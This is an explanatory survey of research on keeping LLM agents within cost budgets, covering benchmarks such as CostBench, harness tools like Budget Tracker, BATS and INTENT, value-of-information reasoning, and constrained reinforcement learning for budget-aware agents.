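*CostBench* (Qian, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on simulated travel planning, such as finding a hotel that suits a user's preferences. Each task was a chain of steps in a fixed order. Each step had its own tool, with a random price between 15 and 25, and combined tools did several consecutive steps in one call. A combined tool cost the sum of its parts plus or minus a small random amount. All routes led to the same answer, so an agent could choose between them on price alone.

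The researchers removed any tool that did the whole task at once. If every shorter stretch of steps had a combined tool, there were 15 routes through a five-step task and 127 through an eight-step task. The table shows how often a model's calls exactly matched the cheapest route. The last row gives the results for a simple rule that picks the tool with the lowest average cost at each step.

| | Five steps | Eight steps |
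|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.5% | 74.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.7% | 35.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 33.6% | 6.3% |
| Lowest average cost at each step | 10.8% | 3.4% |

Models that wrote out more of the possible routes before choosing did better, and they wrote out a smaller share of them as the tasks got longer.

Missing the cheapest route usually wasted very little, however. If the published cost gaps are in the same units as the prices, as they appear to be, the simple rule's five-step plans cost an average of only 0.27 more than the best plan, for a job costing about 100. Unnecessary calls wasted more. On eight-step tasks, GPT-5 overspent by an average of 0.31, but by only 0.03 when Qian and colleagues excluded runs with repeated or extra calls. The models also found the cheapest route more often when the prices of the combined tools varied more, presumably because the best route stood out.

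Ordinary software can solve this kind of problem exactly. If *C*(*k*) is the lowest cost of finishing the first *k* steps, then

*C*(*k*) = the smallest value of *C*(*j*) + price of the tool that does steps *j* + 1 to *k*,

taken over every earlier step *j*. For eight steps, that means looking at 35 prices instead of adding up 127 routes. System R used the same kind of shortcut to choose the order of joins. A harness could offer this calculation as a tool, but only for tasks where it knows beforehand which routes are equivalent.

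The researchers also changed some tasks midway. They told the agent when a tool became unavailable or the user's preferences changed, but they changed prices and removed combined tools without telling it. GPT-5 found the cheapest route about 20 percentage points less often after a price change, and Gemini almost 40 points less often. In the hardest version, GPT-5 found it only 34.9% of the time. Losing a tool altered the best route more than a price change did, yet it lowered these two models' scores by only 5 to 10 points. Price changes likely did more harm because the agents had to notice them on their own, so a harness should probably announce them.

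### One budget for 500 questions

A budget may also have to cover many separate jobs, so the agent has to decide which ones to use paid calls on. *To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem with six open models and GPT-5.5. In one task, the models answered 500 requests to describe something that had come up in real ChatGPT conversations, such as a person or a part number. They could answer from memory or search the web first. Each answer's score was the share of its claims that were correct.

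Searching often made no difference and sometimes made answers worse. GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 without searching and 0.86 when it searched on every question. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, correctly described the color sky blue from memory. After a search, it instead described an English football club nicknamed the Sky Blues, and the answer's score fell from 1 to 0.58. GPT-5.5 would have scored 0.94 if it had searched only when this improved the answer, which was on 39% of the questions. A real agent couldn't achieve this, because the figure comes from picking the better of two answers after seeing both scores.

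For the budget test, each model had an imaginary $10,000 for all 500 questions, and the price of a search ranged from nothing to $10,000. At $20 the model could afford to search for every question, at $100 for a fifth of them, and at $10,000 for only one. Before each question, the prompt gave the price, the total budget, and the number of questions answered and searches made so far. One version also gave the number of searches remaining. In the other, the model had to work it out:

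searches remaining = (10,000 − price × searches made) ÷ price, rounded down.

At $50 a search, a model that has made 120 searches has $4,000 left, enough for 80 more.

None of the models controlled their searches when they had to do this calculation themselves. When the prompt gave them the answer, most searched less as the price rose but still went over the budget. Qwen3-30B-A3B came closest to staying within it, followed by GPT-OSS-120B. Wu and colleagues discuss all six open models here but not GPT-5.5, so a stronger model might do better.

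A harness can easily count searches and refuse any that would exceed the budget. Choosing which questions to search for is harder, and the models did it poorly. The researchers credited each model's searches in order until the budget ran out, so a model that searched too freely used up its allowance on the early questions. Most models gained slightly more from searching when the prompt didn't mention the price, and the Llama and Mistral models gained much more.

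Planning is difficult partly because the model receives questions one at a time, without information about later ones. If it has a budget of 100 searches for 500 questions, it could search only when the expected improvement from searching is in roughly the top fifth of the estimates so far. But those estimates would need to be reasonably accurate.

Wu and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict from a model's hidden states whether the model would answer badly without help. With a budget for helping on 40% of the questions, the classifier raised one Qwen model's score from 0.74 to 0.78. With a 20% budget, it lowered GPT-OSS's score from 0.68 to 0.66. The classifier had the advantage of ranking all 500 questions before using any of the budget. Predicting whether a search would help was harder, because that depends on both what the model knows and what the search returns.

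### Showing the remaining budget at every turn

Some agents have the opposite problem and stop with most of their budget unused. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave agents a web search tool and a tool for opening pages, each with its own call limit. With a limit of 100, an agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged only about 14 searches per question. It stopped because it had settled on an answer or because it was stuck.

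Their Budget Tracker starts by giving the agent brief advice on how to use its tools when a lot or a little of the budget remains. After every tool result, the harness reports how many calls the agent has used and how many are left, with a reminder to use them well. The run ends when the agent answers or exhausts either limit.

The table shows the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find online.

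| | Limit per tool | Correct answers | Searches | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without tracker | 10 | 10.3% | 7.9 | 5.2¢ |
| Without tracker | 30 | 10.5% | 13.8 | 8.0¢ |
| Without tracker | 100 | 12.6% | 14.2 | 9.9¢ |
| With tracker | 10 | 12.8% | 8.5 | 6.8¢ |

Liu, Wang and colleagues report that the tracker reduced costs by 31.3%, but that figure comes from comparing the last two rows, where the limits differ by a factor of ten. At the same limit of 10, the agent with the tracker spent 31% more than the agent without it. It was also right more often, so a correct answer cost about the same, 53 cents with the tracker and 50 cents without. The tracker therefore seems to help the agent make fuller use of a small allowance rather than save money.

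With limits of 100, the tracker improved accuracy for all three models tested on each of three question sets, by 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points. Some of these gains were no larger than the variation between repeated runs. Part of the improvement may also have come from the advice at the start rather than the running count.

A more elaborate system from the same researchers, BATS, also plans and checks the work. It first sorts the clues in a question into those that can suggest answers and those better suited to checking them. It then keeps a branching checklist of what the agent has tried, and explores more or less widely depending on the remaining budget. When the agent proposes an answer, BATS checks it against each condition in the question. It may accept the answer, continue the same line of work or switch to another. Unless it accepts the answer, it replaces the record so far with a short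 summary. BATS keeps starting new attempts until it reaches one of its limits, and then a model chooses the best answer.

With limits of 100, BATS raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on BrowseComp from 12.6% to 24.6%. The ordinary agent had the same limits but used only a fraction of its allowance, so the two did not spend the same amount. When BATS stopped at the first answer that passed its checks, it scored 18.7%, which suggests that about half of the improvement came from continuing past that point. In a comparison based on total cost, BATS still did better than running an ordinary agent several times and taking the most common answer.

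BATS treats the budget as an amount to use up. That suits a user who wants the best answer $5 can buy. But a user who sets a $5 limit as a precaution, and expects to spend 50 cents, would pay for a lot of extra searching.

### Checking the rest of the plan before a paid call

A running count shows what an agent has already spent, but not whether the remaining budget will cover the rest of the task. *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that overspent even though it could see every price. A user asked for Google's quarterly cash flow, balance sheet, income statement and financial ratios, with a budget of 50 credits. The agent bought the cash flow data for 38 credits, noted that it had 12 left, and said it would use them for the balance sheet. The balance sheet cost 23, which took the total to 61.

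Their system, INTENT, checks a paid call before the harness runs it. It has the agent continue its plan in simulation, with a small model writing plausible successful results for the tools, until the agent reaches an answer. A second small model estimates the chance that each call would really give the agent what it wanted. INTENT then divides each price by this chance, as the CVQ measure does for database queries, to get the expected cost if the agent keeps retrying until it succeeds. INTENT approves the proposed call if the agent can afford it and

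*r* × Σ(price ÷ chance of success) ≤ remaining budget,

where the sum covers all the calls in the simulated plan. The researchers set *r* to 0.5, partly because an agent learns from failed attempts and may need fewer retries than the formula assumes. A higher setting makes the system more cautious.

If INTENT rejects a call, it shows the agent the predicted calls with their prices and chances of success, and the agent has to revise its plan. Once INTENT approves a plan, it lets later calls through without another simulation as long as they match the plan and the agent can afford them.

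In the Google case, INTENT gave the 38-credit call a 35% chance of success, so its expected cost was about 109 credits. The simulated plan also included the income statement, at about 11 credits. Half of the combined cost was about 60 credits, which was over the budget, so INTENT rejected the call. The agent next proposed a 7-credit tool with only a 2% chance of success. Its expected cost was 350 credits, and half of that was 175, so INTENT rejected it too. The agent then found a 9-credit source for the cash flow data, bought the other two statements for 11 and 23 credits, and finished at 43 credits.

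Liu, Tian and colleagues present this as a success. The agent stayed within its budget, but it didn't buy the right information, and one of its figures was wrong. The user wanted the current ratio, which is current assets divided by current liabilities. The agent calculated current liabilities as total liabilities minus shareholders' equity, which isn't a valid formula, and arrived at a ratio of 0.73.

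The full test had 765 tasks, each with a budget of 50 credits and random prices between 5 and 50 credits per call, so an average call cost more than half the budget. The table shows the share of runs that stayed within the budget and the share that also solved the task, according to a judge model.

| | GPT-4.1 mini, within budget | GPT-4.1 mini, solved | GPT-5 nano, within budget | GPT-5 nano, solved |
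|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices hidden | 34.5% | 19.1% | 24.7% | 18.1% |
| Prices and spending shown | 67.2% | 30.9% | 87.6% | 48.5% |
| Over-budget branches cut off | 100% | 44.9% | 100% | 57.2% |
| BATS | 100% | 53.0% | 100% | 52.8% |
| INTENT | 100% | 63.8% | 100% | 76.0% |

Simulating later calls accounts for only a small part of the gain. A version of INTENT that considered just the next call, using its price and chance of success, still solved 60.2% of the tasks with GPT-4.1 mini. Assuming every call would succeed reduced the result to 59.3%.

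INTENT also used about three times as many tokens as only showing the agent the prices, and the researchers didn't count these tokens toward the 50-credit budget. The extra tokens are easy to justify when a call costs several dollars, but not when it costs a cent. The two small models also need training on records of past tool calls, although a few thousand records were enough for good results.

The researchers drew the prices at random, so price had no connection with quality. A real source may be more expensive because its data is better, so a good substitute at a fifth of the price would probably be harder to find.

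### When another look is worth its price

Often an agent could act now or pay to find out more first. Decision theory has a simple rule for this choice. The value of the information is

expected result if the agent looks first − expected result if it acts now,

leaving out the price of looking. The agent should pay for the information only if this value is higher than the price. After each look, it works out the value again and stops once the next look is no longer worth it.

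Suppose an agent has to fix a bug that is in either file A or file B, and it thinks there is a 60% chance that the bug is in A. Fixing the wrong file wastes $10. If the agent acts now, it should choose A, and its expected loss is 0.4 × $10 = $4. A test that always identifies the right file would remove this loss, so it is worth $4, and the agent should run it only if it costs less than that.

Now suppose the test is right only 80% of the time. The agent would follow whichever result it got, and it would be wrong 20% of the time, for an expected loss of $2. The test is therefore worth only $2, so the agent shouldn't pay $3 for it.

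If the agent had been 90% sure of file A, the same test would be worth nothing. Even after a result pointing to B, A would still be more likely (0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, against 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 for B), so the agent would choose A whatever the test showed. Information has value only if it could change what the agent does, so an agent has good reason to skip a third search that can only confirm the first two.

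Each of these calculations needs a probability, which a price list doesn't include. In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) estimated the probabilities separately and put them in the prompt. The model then had to weigh them against the cost of looking for more information.

The first test was a game with three boxes, one of which holds a prize. The model can open a box to check it, but each check multiplies the final reward by a factor γ between 0 and 1. The best strategy is to guess as soon as one box has a probability above γ, and otherwise to check the most likely box. For example, if the probabilities are 50%, 30% and 20%, the model should check the first box when γ is 0.9 but guess it immediately when γ is 0.4.

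Qwen3-8B followed the best strategy in 23% of games when it wasn't told the probabilities and in 94% when it was. No player could follow the strategy reliably without knowing the probabilities, so the 23% isn't really evidence of poor reasoning. Better evidence comes from the model with its thinking mode off, which followed the strategy only 20% of the time even when it was told the probabilities.

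The second test used 1,000 questions about little-known facts, with one optional search. If *p* is the model's chance of answering correctly from memory and *q* is its chance after searching, the rule is to search when

*q* × γ ≥ *p*.

Ding and colleagues estimated *p* by asking the model how confident it was, then correcting that figure using results from other questions. The correction reduced the typical gap between the model's stated confidence and its real accuracy from 62 percentage points to 3.

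The model was right 22.6% of the time when it never searched and 57.8% when it always did. For an average question, searching is therefore worthwhile if γ is above 22.6 ÷ 57.8, or about 0.39. When the price is in money, searching is worthwhile if it costs less than the improvement in accuracy multiplied by the value of a correct answer. At one cent per search, ignoring the cost of tokens, a correct answer must be worth more than $0.01 ÷ 0.352, or about three cents.

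Giving the model the probabilities raised its average reward from 0.283 to 0.293, a much smaller gain than in the box game. The model also adjusted better to the price of searching, doing more of it when the price was low and less when it was high.

The third test asked the model to read a data file whose format it didn't know. It could pay to check one detail of the format at a time, or write the code straight away and risk a failure. A small predictor guessed the format from the file's name and was right about 67% of the time. With these guesses in the prompt, the average reward rose from 0.229 to 0.240, but accuracy fell from 95.8% to 94.5%. Reinforcement learning without the guesses raised the reward to 0.259, but it taught the model to check the format first every time, whatever the price. Reinforcement learning with the guesses raised the reward to 0.268, and the model sometimes tried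 the code first when the price of doing so was low.

### Whether telling the agent the price is enough

In the tests by Liu, Tian and colleagues, agents spent less when they were shown prices and their own spending. The average cost of a task fell from 102 credits to 43 for GPT-4.1 mini, and from 146 to 38 for GPT-5 nano. Both averages are below the limit of 50, but a third of GPT-4.1 mini's runs still exceeded it. One poor choice can put a run over the limit when a single call can use most of the budget.

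The results for Budget Tracker look more encouraging because the harness kept agents from exceeding their limits. Each call used only a tenth or a hundredth of an allowance. The agents' main fault was giving up too early, and reminding them that they had calls left helped. In the test by Wu and colleagues, the models also saw how many calls remained, but they had to stop themselves and make 500 separate decisions. Showing an agent its remaining calls can therefore encourage it to use its budget without making it keep to the limit.

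BATS nearly doubled accuracy in its developers' test, but when Liu, Tian and colleagues tested it with GPT-5 nano, it did worse than cutting off branches that went over budget. The developers' test gave the agent enough calls to explore, check and start again, while most tasks in the second test allowed only a few calls, so planning for several attempts was of little use. Liu, Tian and colleagues also had to adapt BATS to a shared budget, because it was designed for a separate limit on each tool.

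CostBench had no spending limit and every route was sure to work, so its agents needed only the prices and correct arithmetic. GPT-5 did this well on short tasks. Real tools can fail, so the plan with the lowest listed price may not be the cheapest once failures are counted. Of the three sources of cash flow data the agent considered, the one with the lowest price, 7 credits, had an expected cost of 350 credits.

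Most of these tests used small models or models from 2025, and current models probably make fewer mistakes in arithmetic. In any case, a harness can do the arithmetic and enforce the budget. But even a much better model can't tell from a price list how often a tool returns what it needs, so the harness should also record how often each tool's calls succeed and give the agent those rates with the prices.

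## Reinforcement learning with a budget

Reinforcement learning can also teach an agent, through practice, which calls are worth the resources they use. If the training score depends on resource use as well as success, the agent may learn to work within a budget without being given explicit rules.

Most of the theory comes from work on simulated cars, robots and dialogue systems. Some methods limit the resources an agent uses on average, while others limit what it uses in every run. An agent that stays within an average limit can still regularly exceed a hard cap on individual runs.

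### Reward, policy and cost

The reward is the score an agent earns for its work. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing what to do, and it gives the probability of each action in each situation, or state. A Markov decision process is a model of step-by-step choice in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. The aim of reinforcement learning is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward.

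A constrained Markov decision process counts costs separately and puts a limit on their total. Carrara, Laroche and colleagues (2019), in *Budgeted Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Space*, write the problem as

maximize E[Σ γᵗ × rewardₜ], subject to E[Σ γᵗ × costₜ] ≤ β.

E is the average over many runs, *t* counts the steps, and β is the budget. The number γ is slightly below 1, so later steps count a little less. In the examples below, γ is 1, so both sums are plain totals.

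Subtracting the cost from the reward at a fixed rate would be simpler, but somebody would have to choose the rate, and a user can usually say "spend at most $5" but not how much task success a dollar is worth. Carrara and colleagues add that a high reward can then make up for a high cost, so the designer can't control how much the agent spends. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) uses the constrained form for a language model that handles customer conversations, with a limit on the total cost of its decisions.

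### A price that adjusts itself

The standard way to solve such a problem is the Lagrangian method. It puts a price λ on each unit of cost and trains the agent to maximize

expected reward − λ × (expected cost − limit).

After each round of training, the program updates the price:

new λ = λ + step size × (average cost − limit),

or zero if that number is negative. The price therefore rises when the agent spends too much and falls when it spends too little.

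Suppose an agent with a limit of 5 units has to choose between two options, and it has already used either 0 or 4 units, with equal probability. Option A uses 4 units and earns a reward of 10, and option B uses 1 unit and earns a reward of 3. Earlier use averages 2 units, so a run uses 6 units on average if the agent always picks A, and 3 if it always picks B.

At a price of λ, A is worth 10 − 4λ and B is worth 3 − λ. The agent chooses A when λ is below 7/3 (about 2.33) and B when it is above. A fixed price on either side of that point therefore gives an average cost of 6 or 3, not 5.

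An adjustable price can do better. If the price starts at zero and the step size is 0.1, the agent first picks A. It overspends by 1 each round, which raises the price by 0.1 each time until it reaches 2.4. The agent then switches to B and underspends by 2, which lowers the price to 2.2. Two more rounds of A bring it back to 2.4. From then on, the agent picks A in two rounds out of three, and the average cost is (6 + 6 + 3) ÷ 3 = 5.

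Training can penalize several kinds of resource use at once. *CAPO* (2026) sets one penalty for excess tool use and another for requests to humans, and adjusts both during training. It uses them to train a model that rewrites the agent's instructions, while the agent itself stays the same.

### An average limit and a hard cap

An agent that picks A two thirds of the time earns 3 + 7 × 2/3 = 7.67 on average and meets the average limit of 5. But if it can't see what it has spent, it will pick A just as often after spending 4 as after spending 0. It therefore spends 8 in one run out of three, and a hard cap of 5 would stop those runs.

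If the agent can see how much it has spent, it can pick A after spending 0 and B after spending 4. It then earns an average reward of 6.5 and never spends more than 5. The table gives the best average reward under each kind of limit.

| | Average reward | Runs over 5 units |
|---|---|---|
| Average limit, spending hidden | 7.67 | 33% |
| Average limit, spending visible | 7.67 | 17% or more |
| Hard cap, spending hidden | 3 | 0% |
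| Hard cap, spending visible | 6.5 | 0% |

Seeing its spending does not increase the agent's reward under the average limit. It more than doubles the reward under the hard cap, because otherwise the only safe policy is to always choose B.

An average limit is too weak for some tasks. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of landing a plane, where a 99% chance of a safe landing may not be good enough. Its method adds the remaining budget to the state and subtracts each cost as it occurs. If the budget falls below zero, a large penalty replaces the normal score. In theory the penalty should be infinite, but training needs a finite number, so the result is an approximation. Varying the starting budget during training can produce one policy that works for a range of budgets.

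In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs with Application to Constrained RL*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2020) also require the agent to stay within the limit in every run. They think this describes real situations better than a limit on the average does.

Another approach is to predict the cost of each action and rule out those that would exceed the budget. In *Beyond Hard Constraints*, Brahmanage and Kumar (2026) train a model to estimate the lowest future cost possible after a given action. If that estimate is more than the remaining budget, the agent can't take the action. With 3 units left, for example, it couldn't pick option A, even if A's expected reward were much higher. This is close to what a query planner does, except that the estimates come from recorded experience instead of a formula. One test used records of ship traffic in the Singapore Strait, where learning by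 trial and error would be dangerous.

The check is less reliable when costs are uncertain. An action that costs either 0 or 10, with equal chances, has an expected cost of 5, so it would pass a check against a budget of 5 but exceed that budget half the time. Brahmanage and Kumar note that subtracting each cost from the budget is enough only when the results of actions are certain. When results are uncertain, they track a different quantity and again aim to meet the limit on average.

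### Making the budget an input

The basic Lagrangian method trains a policy for one budget. If one user has $3 and another has $10, each needs a separately trained policy. Carrara and colleagues instead make the budget an input, so a single policy can serve both. At each step, the policy chooses an action and sets the budget for the next step.

Their method learns two values for every choice, the expected future reward and the expected future cost. The policy can choose an action outright or pick at random between several. It looks for the combination with the highest expected reward among those whose expected cost is within the budget, and if there is a tie it takes the one that costs least. The best combination never needs more than two actions. If one costs *q*₁, the other costs *q*₂, and the budget β is between them, the probability of taking the more expensive action is

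(β − *q*₁) ÷ (*q*₂ − *q*₁).

With a budget of 3 for the choice between A and B, the share of A is (3 − 1) ÷ (4 − 1) = 2/3, the same as before. The budget is 3 because the agent starts with 5 units and its earlier work costs 2 on average. The agent sets this budget before it knows what the earlier work will actually cost, and keeps it at 3 whether that work used 0 units or 4. This keeps the average total cost within the limit, but one run in three would still go over a cap of 5.

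The two values are linked over time by a Bellman equation, which defines the value of a choice now in terms of the choices that follow. In words, the value of an action is its immediate reward and cost, plus the average value of what the policy will do next with the budget it has been left. In symbols,

*Q*(*s*, β, *a*, β′) = *R*(*s*, *a*) + γ × Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) × *V*(*s*′, β′)

*V*(*s*′, β′) = Σ π(*a*′, β″ | *s*′, β′) × *Q*(*s*′, β′, *a*′, β″).

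Here *s* is the state, *a* is the action, and a prime mark means one step later. *P* is the probability of reaching the next state, and π is the rule for choosing the best combination that fits the budget. *Q*, *R* and *V* each hold two numbers, one for reward and one for cost.

Carrara and colleagues prove that the best possible values satisfy this equation, and that a policy that follows the rule with those values is optimal. They also prove that a common way of finding the values, which is to start with a guess and apply the Bellman equation repeatedly, may fail. In ordinary reinforcement learning, every round brings any starting guess closer to the right answer, but with a budget, a round can increase the error.

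A small difference in estimated cost can make a large difference in expected reward. For example, one set of estimates might put the cost of doing nothing at zero and the cost of a valuable action at one cent, while a second set puts them at one cent and two cents. With a budget of one cent, the agent can afford the valuable action only under the first set. In the researchers' experiments the values still settled down, and they suspect this happens whenever reward doesn't rise too steeply with cost.

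One experiment used a simulated phone system that fills in a form, such as a restaurant booking. It can ask the caller to speak, which risks mishearing, or to type on the keypad, which risks a hang-up. The budget limits the risk of a hang-up. In another experiment, a car on a two-lane road can overtake slow traffic by driving on the wrong side, and the budget limits the share of time it spends there. The single budgeted policy did almost as well as ten policies, each trained by the Lagrangian method with a different fixed penalty weight, and its results varied less between training runs.

 

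The phone system kept to all its budgets, again on average. With a budget of zero, the car still spent about 10% of its time on the wrong side of the road because the learned values underestimated the cost. A policy that takes a budget as input therefore needs accurate cost estimates to stay within that budget reliably.

The agent also has to practice with small budgets to make good estimates for them. In a maze with a safe corridor and a risky one with a higher reward, an agent that explored only for reward collected almost all its experience in the risky corridor, and did badly when it later had a small budget for risk. Choosing the starting budget at random during practice corrected this.

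### Deciding whether to act at all

Sometimes the best way to save money is to do nothing for a step. Mguni, Sootla and colleagues (2022), in *Timing Is Everything*, train two policies together. One proposes an action, and the other decides whether the agent should take it. The value of a state is the larger of

reward − cost of acting + γ × expected later value, if the agent acts, and

reward + γ × expected later value, if it doesn't.

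The cost is part of the score here, so there is no sudden change when an action slightly exceeds a budget. The paper proves that repeated updates do converge in this case. It also describes a version for an agent that may act only a fixed number of times, which adds the number of remaining actions to the state and penalizes the agent for exceeding the limit.

In one test, the agent moved money between a safe and a risky investment and paid a fee for each move. Its average score was 26.4, compared with 19.6 for PPO, a standard training method, on its own. In a driving test that penalized every use of the accelerator or brake, the agent scored 2.63 and PPO scored 0.24. In a third test, a car on a single-lane road lost points for driving too slowly, and lost more in some zones than in others. As the researchers raised the penalty for accelerating, the car reserved acceleration for the zones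 where driving too slowly lost the most points.

A language-model agent makes a similar choice when it decides whether to spend part of its budget on another search. But it has far more possible states and actions than these simulated cars, so researchers have mostly trained such agents by scoring whole runs.

### Training language-model agents with a budget

A language model can take a budget as input without any change to its design, because the harness can write the number into the context. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, researchers at Apple and the University of Oxford trained two small Qwen3.5 models this way, with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters. Most of the work used AppWorld, where an agent writes Python code to carry out requests in simulated apps, such as a music player or a payment service. They also used BabyAI,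 where an agent moves around a grid and handles objects.

A separate agent was trained for each kind of budget, which could be steps, calls to the apps, or tokens. The token budget covered only what the agent wrote, not what it reread, so an agent could stay within it and still run up a large bill.

Each attempt had one of six budgets, chosen at random. For the larger model, the step budgets ranged from 10 to 29. The prompt gave the total budget and advice such as putting several calls into one step. After every turn, the harness reported the remaining budget. The model made eight attempts at the same task with the same budget, and training reinforced those that scored above the group's average.

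The researchers compared eleven ways of scoring an attempt. One ignored the budget and gave 1 for success and 0 for failure. Among the others, the most consistent combined two penalties:

score = success − ½ × excess − price, if the run goes over budget.

The excess is the overspending as a share of the budget, capped at 1. With a budget of 10 steps and a price of 0.3, an agent that succeeds in 12 steps scores 1 − 0.1 − 0.3 = 0.6. The price can't exceed 0.5, so a success that goes over budget never scores less than a failure within budget, which scores 0.

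The method uses a Lagrange multiplier but adjusts it according to how often the agent goes over budget, not its average spending. The target is at most 5% of runs over budget. If 45% of the larger model's runs exceeded a given budget, the multiplier for that budget would rise by 0.06 × (0.45 − 0.05) = 0.024, and it would reach its maximum after 21 such updates. Each budget has its own multiplier because otherwise the agent could exceed the small budgets too often and make up for it by staying within the large ones.

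Limiting the share of runs that overspend is a compromise between an average limit and a hard cap. In the example with options A and B, an agent that can see its spending could use the 5% allowance by picking A in a tenth of the runs where it has already spent 4. It would then earn 6.85, compared with 6.5 under a hard cap.

### What the training changed

Untrained models often failed to complete tasks within budget, even when told what the budget was. With a budget of 36 steps, the 9-billion-parameter model completed 37% of tasks within budget and the smaller one 19%. Training on success alone helped, but those agents still often went over budget, even though they received the same budget messages. Training on the better budget-based scores increased both the share of tasks completed within budget and the share of runs that stayed within it.

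The table compares several ways of scoring a run that goes over budget. The gap is the average difference, in percentage points, between the share of tasks a method completed within budget and the best share any method achieved at the same budget.

| What happens when a run goes over budget | Average gap |
|---|---|
| Adjustable price plus a penalty for the excess | 2.9 |
| Score of 0, even for a success | 3.3 |
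| Score of −1, even for a success | 6.0 |
| Adjustable price only | 7.5 |
| Harness stops the run at the limit | 7.6 |
| Penalty for the excess only | 14.0 |

Giving a score of 0 worked better than stopping the run, perhaps because an agent that continues past the limit generates examples of overspending that training can discourage. Agents trained with a score of −1 generally stayed within budget most often, but they completed fewer tasks. When the adjustable penalty is used alone and all eight attempts at a task go over budget, they all receive the same penalty, so training can't distinguish a small overrun from a large one.

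The smaller differences in the table may be due to chance, since the researchers trained most of the agents only once. When they repeated the training for the method in the last row, the results differed by about ten percentage points at some budgets.

Three of the budget-trained agents also made more calls per step when they had fewer steps. They made about 1.9 calls per step with a budget of 10 steps, and 1.5 or 1.6 with a budget of 32. The agent trained on success alone made about one call per step whatever its budget. When the budget limited calls instead of steps, combining calls in one step didn't use less of the budget, and the number of calls depended much more on the difficulty of the task than on the budget.

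The improvements carried over to step budgets that the agents hadn't seen in training, from 4 to 36, and to 417 harder AppWorld tasks, some involving unfamiliar apps. They also held on ASTRA, a set of personal-assistant tasks with email, calendars and contacts. The researchers adapted ASTRA's tools to the same Python format and used the same step-budget instructions, which made the test more similar to training. No agent stayed within budget every time, and the researchers say that enforcing a strict limit still requires a cutoff.

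### Training without a running count

A harness doesn't have to keep showing the remaining budget. *One Policy, Any Budget* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained small models to answer questions with a limited number of Wikipedia searches. In the first phase, the harness reported the searches used and remaining at every turn, and the prompt told the model to consider whether another search was worthwhile. The budget started at five searches and fell to one. In the second phase, the model received only the total budget at the start and had to keep count itself.

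A correct answer earned a bonus based on

(budget − searches used) ÷ budget.

With a budget of five searches, the bonus was 0.8 after one search and 0.2 after four. The training program multiplied this bonus by a second number, based on how the attempt's search count compared with the lowest count among correct attempts at the same question. It also reduced the bonus on questions that the model usually got wrong, so that the model wouldn't sacrifice accuracy to save searches.

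With a budget of five searches, the trained Qwen2.5-7B model answered an average of 43.1% of questions correctly across seven question sets, compared with 40.3% for the best of the other methods. On one set, Bamboogle, its accuracy rose from about 40% with five searches to about 42% with eight, a larger budget than any used in training. Sun and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had learned to spread its searches in proportion to the budget.

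The model may have mostly learned to search less. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts, the published scores imply that the trained Llama model made about 1.06 searches per question with a budget of five. Search-R1, an earlier method, made about 1.54 and got fewer answers right. The reduction is real, but an agent that uses about one of its five allowed searches rarely has to decide how to ration them.

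### Prediction or habit

The agents in both studies respond to the budget they are given. They may be estimating how much work is left and comparing it with the budget, or they may have learned a simpler rule that involves no forecast, such as combining more calls when the budget is low.

Most of the published results fit either explanation. An agent with a habit of combining calls would also do well at budgets between those it trained on, and it could use the same habit on ASTRA, where the instructions and the format of the calls were nearly the same. The agents used more steps on harder tasks, but so did the agent trained on success alone, because harder tasks take longer. In the study by Sun and colleagues, each search removes half of the first part of the bonus when the budget is two, but only a fifth when it is five. A model could therefore learn to search more freely when it is given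 a larger budget, without estimating what a question needs.

Searching is therefore penalized less under a larger budget, so a model could learn to search more when it reads a larger budget, without estimating how much searching a question needs.

One BabyAI run offers some evidence of planning. With a budget of seven turns, the agent wrote that its route should take at most five, and it finished in four. The researchers picked this run as an illustration, so it doesn't show how accurate such estimates usually are.

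The language-model agents learn only from the scores of whole runs, so their training also produces no cost forecast to check. Carrara and colleagues' method learns an explicit estimate of future cost, which they could compare with what the car did to find the error. The subtitle of *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026), "Safety Gains Without Anticipation", suggests that an agent can become safer without learning to look ahead.

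A useful test would change the displayed budget without changing how many calls the agent can make. In training, each call always used one unit. Researchers could tell an agent that it has 20 units and that each call now uses two, which allows ten calls, the same number as a budget of 10 did in training. An agent that works out how many calls it can make should behave as it would with the original budget of 10, while one that has learned to react to the displayed number would behave as if it had 20 calls.

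Passing this test would show that the agent can convert a budget into calls, but not that it can forecast the cost of a whole task. To test forecasting, researchers could keep the budget at 12 steps and vary the amount of work, for example by asking the agent to email everyone on a list of 5 or 50 contacts. They would look at what the agent does just after reading the list, before the extra work has used any steps. They would also need to give the same tasks to an agent trained on success alone, because a long list might lead any agent to write a loop.

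A more direct test would be to stop recorded runs partway through, as Lin and colleagues did, and ask both agents how many more steps the work will take. If training with a budget teaches prediction, the budget-trained agent should give more accurate estimates, even when the record shows no budget.

The Apple and Oxford researchers may already have some of the data. For token budgets, they instruct the agent to begin each step by stating how many tokens it will use, and the harness then reports how many it used. They don't report how close the two numbers were. Even close agreement would be hard to interpret, because they also instruct the agent to keep to its stated number.

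## Using estimates to stop, hold back or ask permission

Training can teach an agent to use fewer resources, but somebody still has to decide what the agent should do when a job looks likely to use too many. It can carry on, switch to a method that uses less, stop, or ask the user. The right choice depends on how much the result is worth, how much the job will most likely use, and how much it could use at worst.

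### From an estimate to a decision

Take a task that is worth $50 to the user. Nine times in ten it costs $5, and otherwise it costs $300, perhaps because the agent gets stuck on a failing test. If the agent always runs to the end, the average cost is 0.9 × $5 + 0.1 × $300 = $34.50, and the user comes out $15.50 ahead. If the agent gives up on reaching $20, the average gain is

0.9 × $45 − 0.1 × $20 = $38.50.

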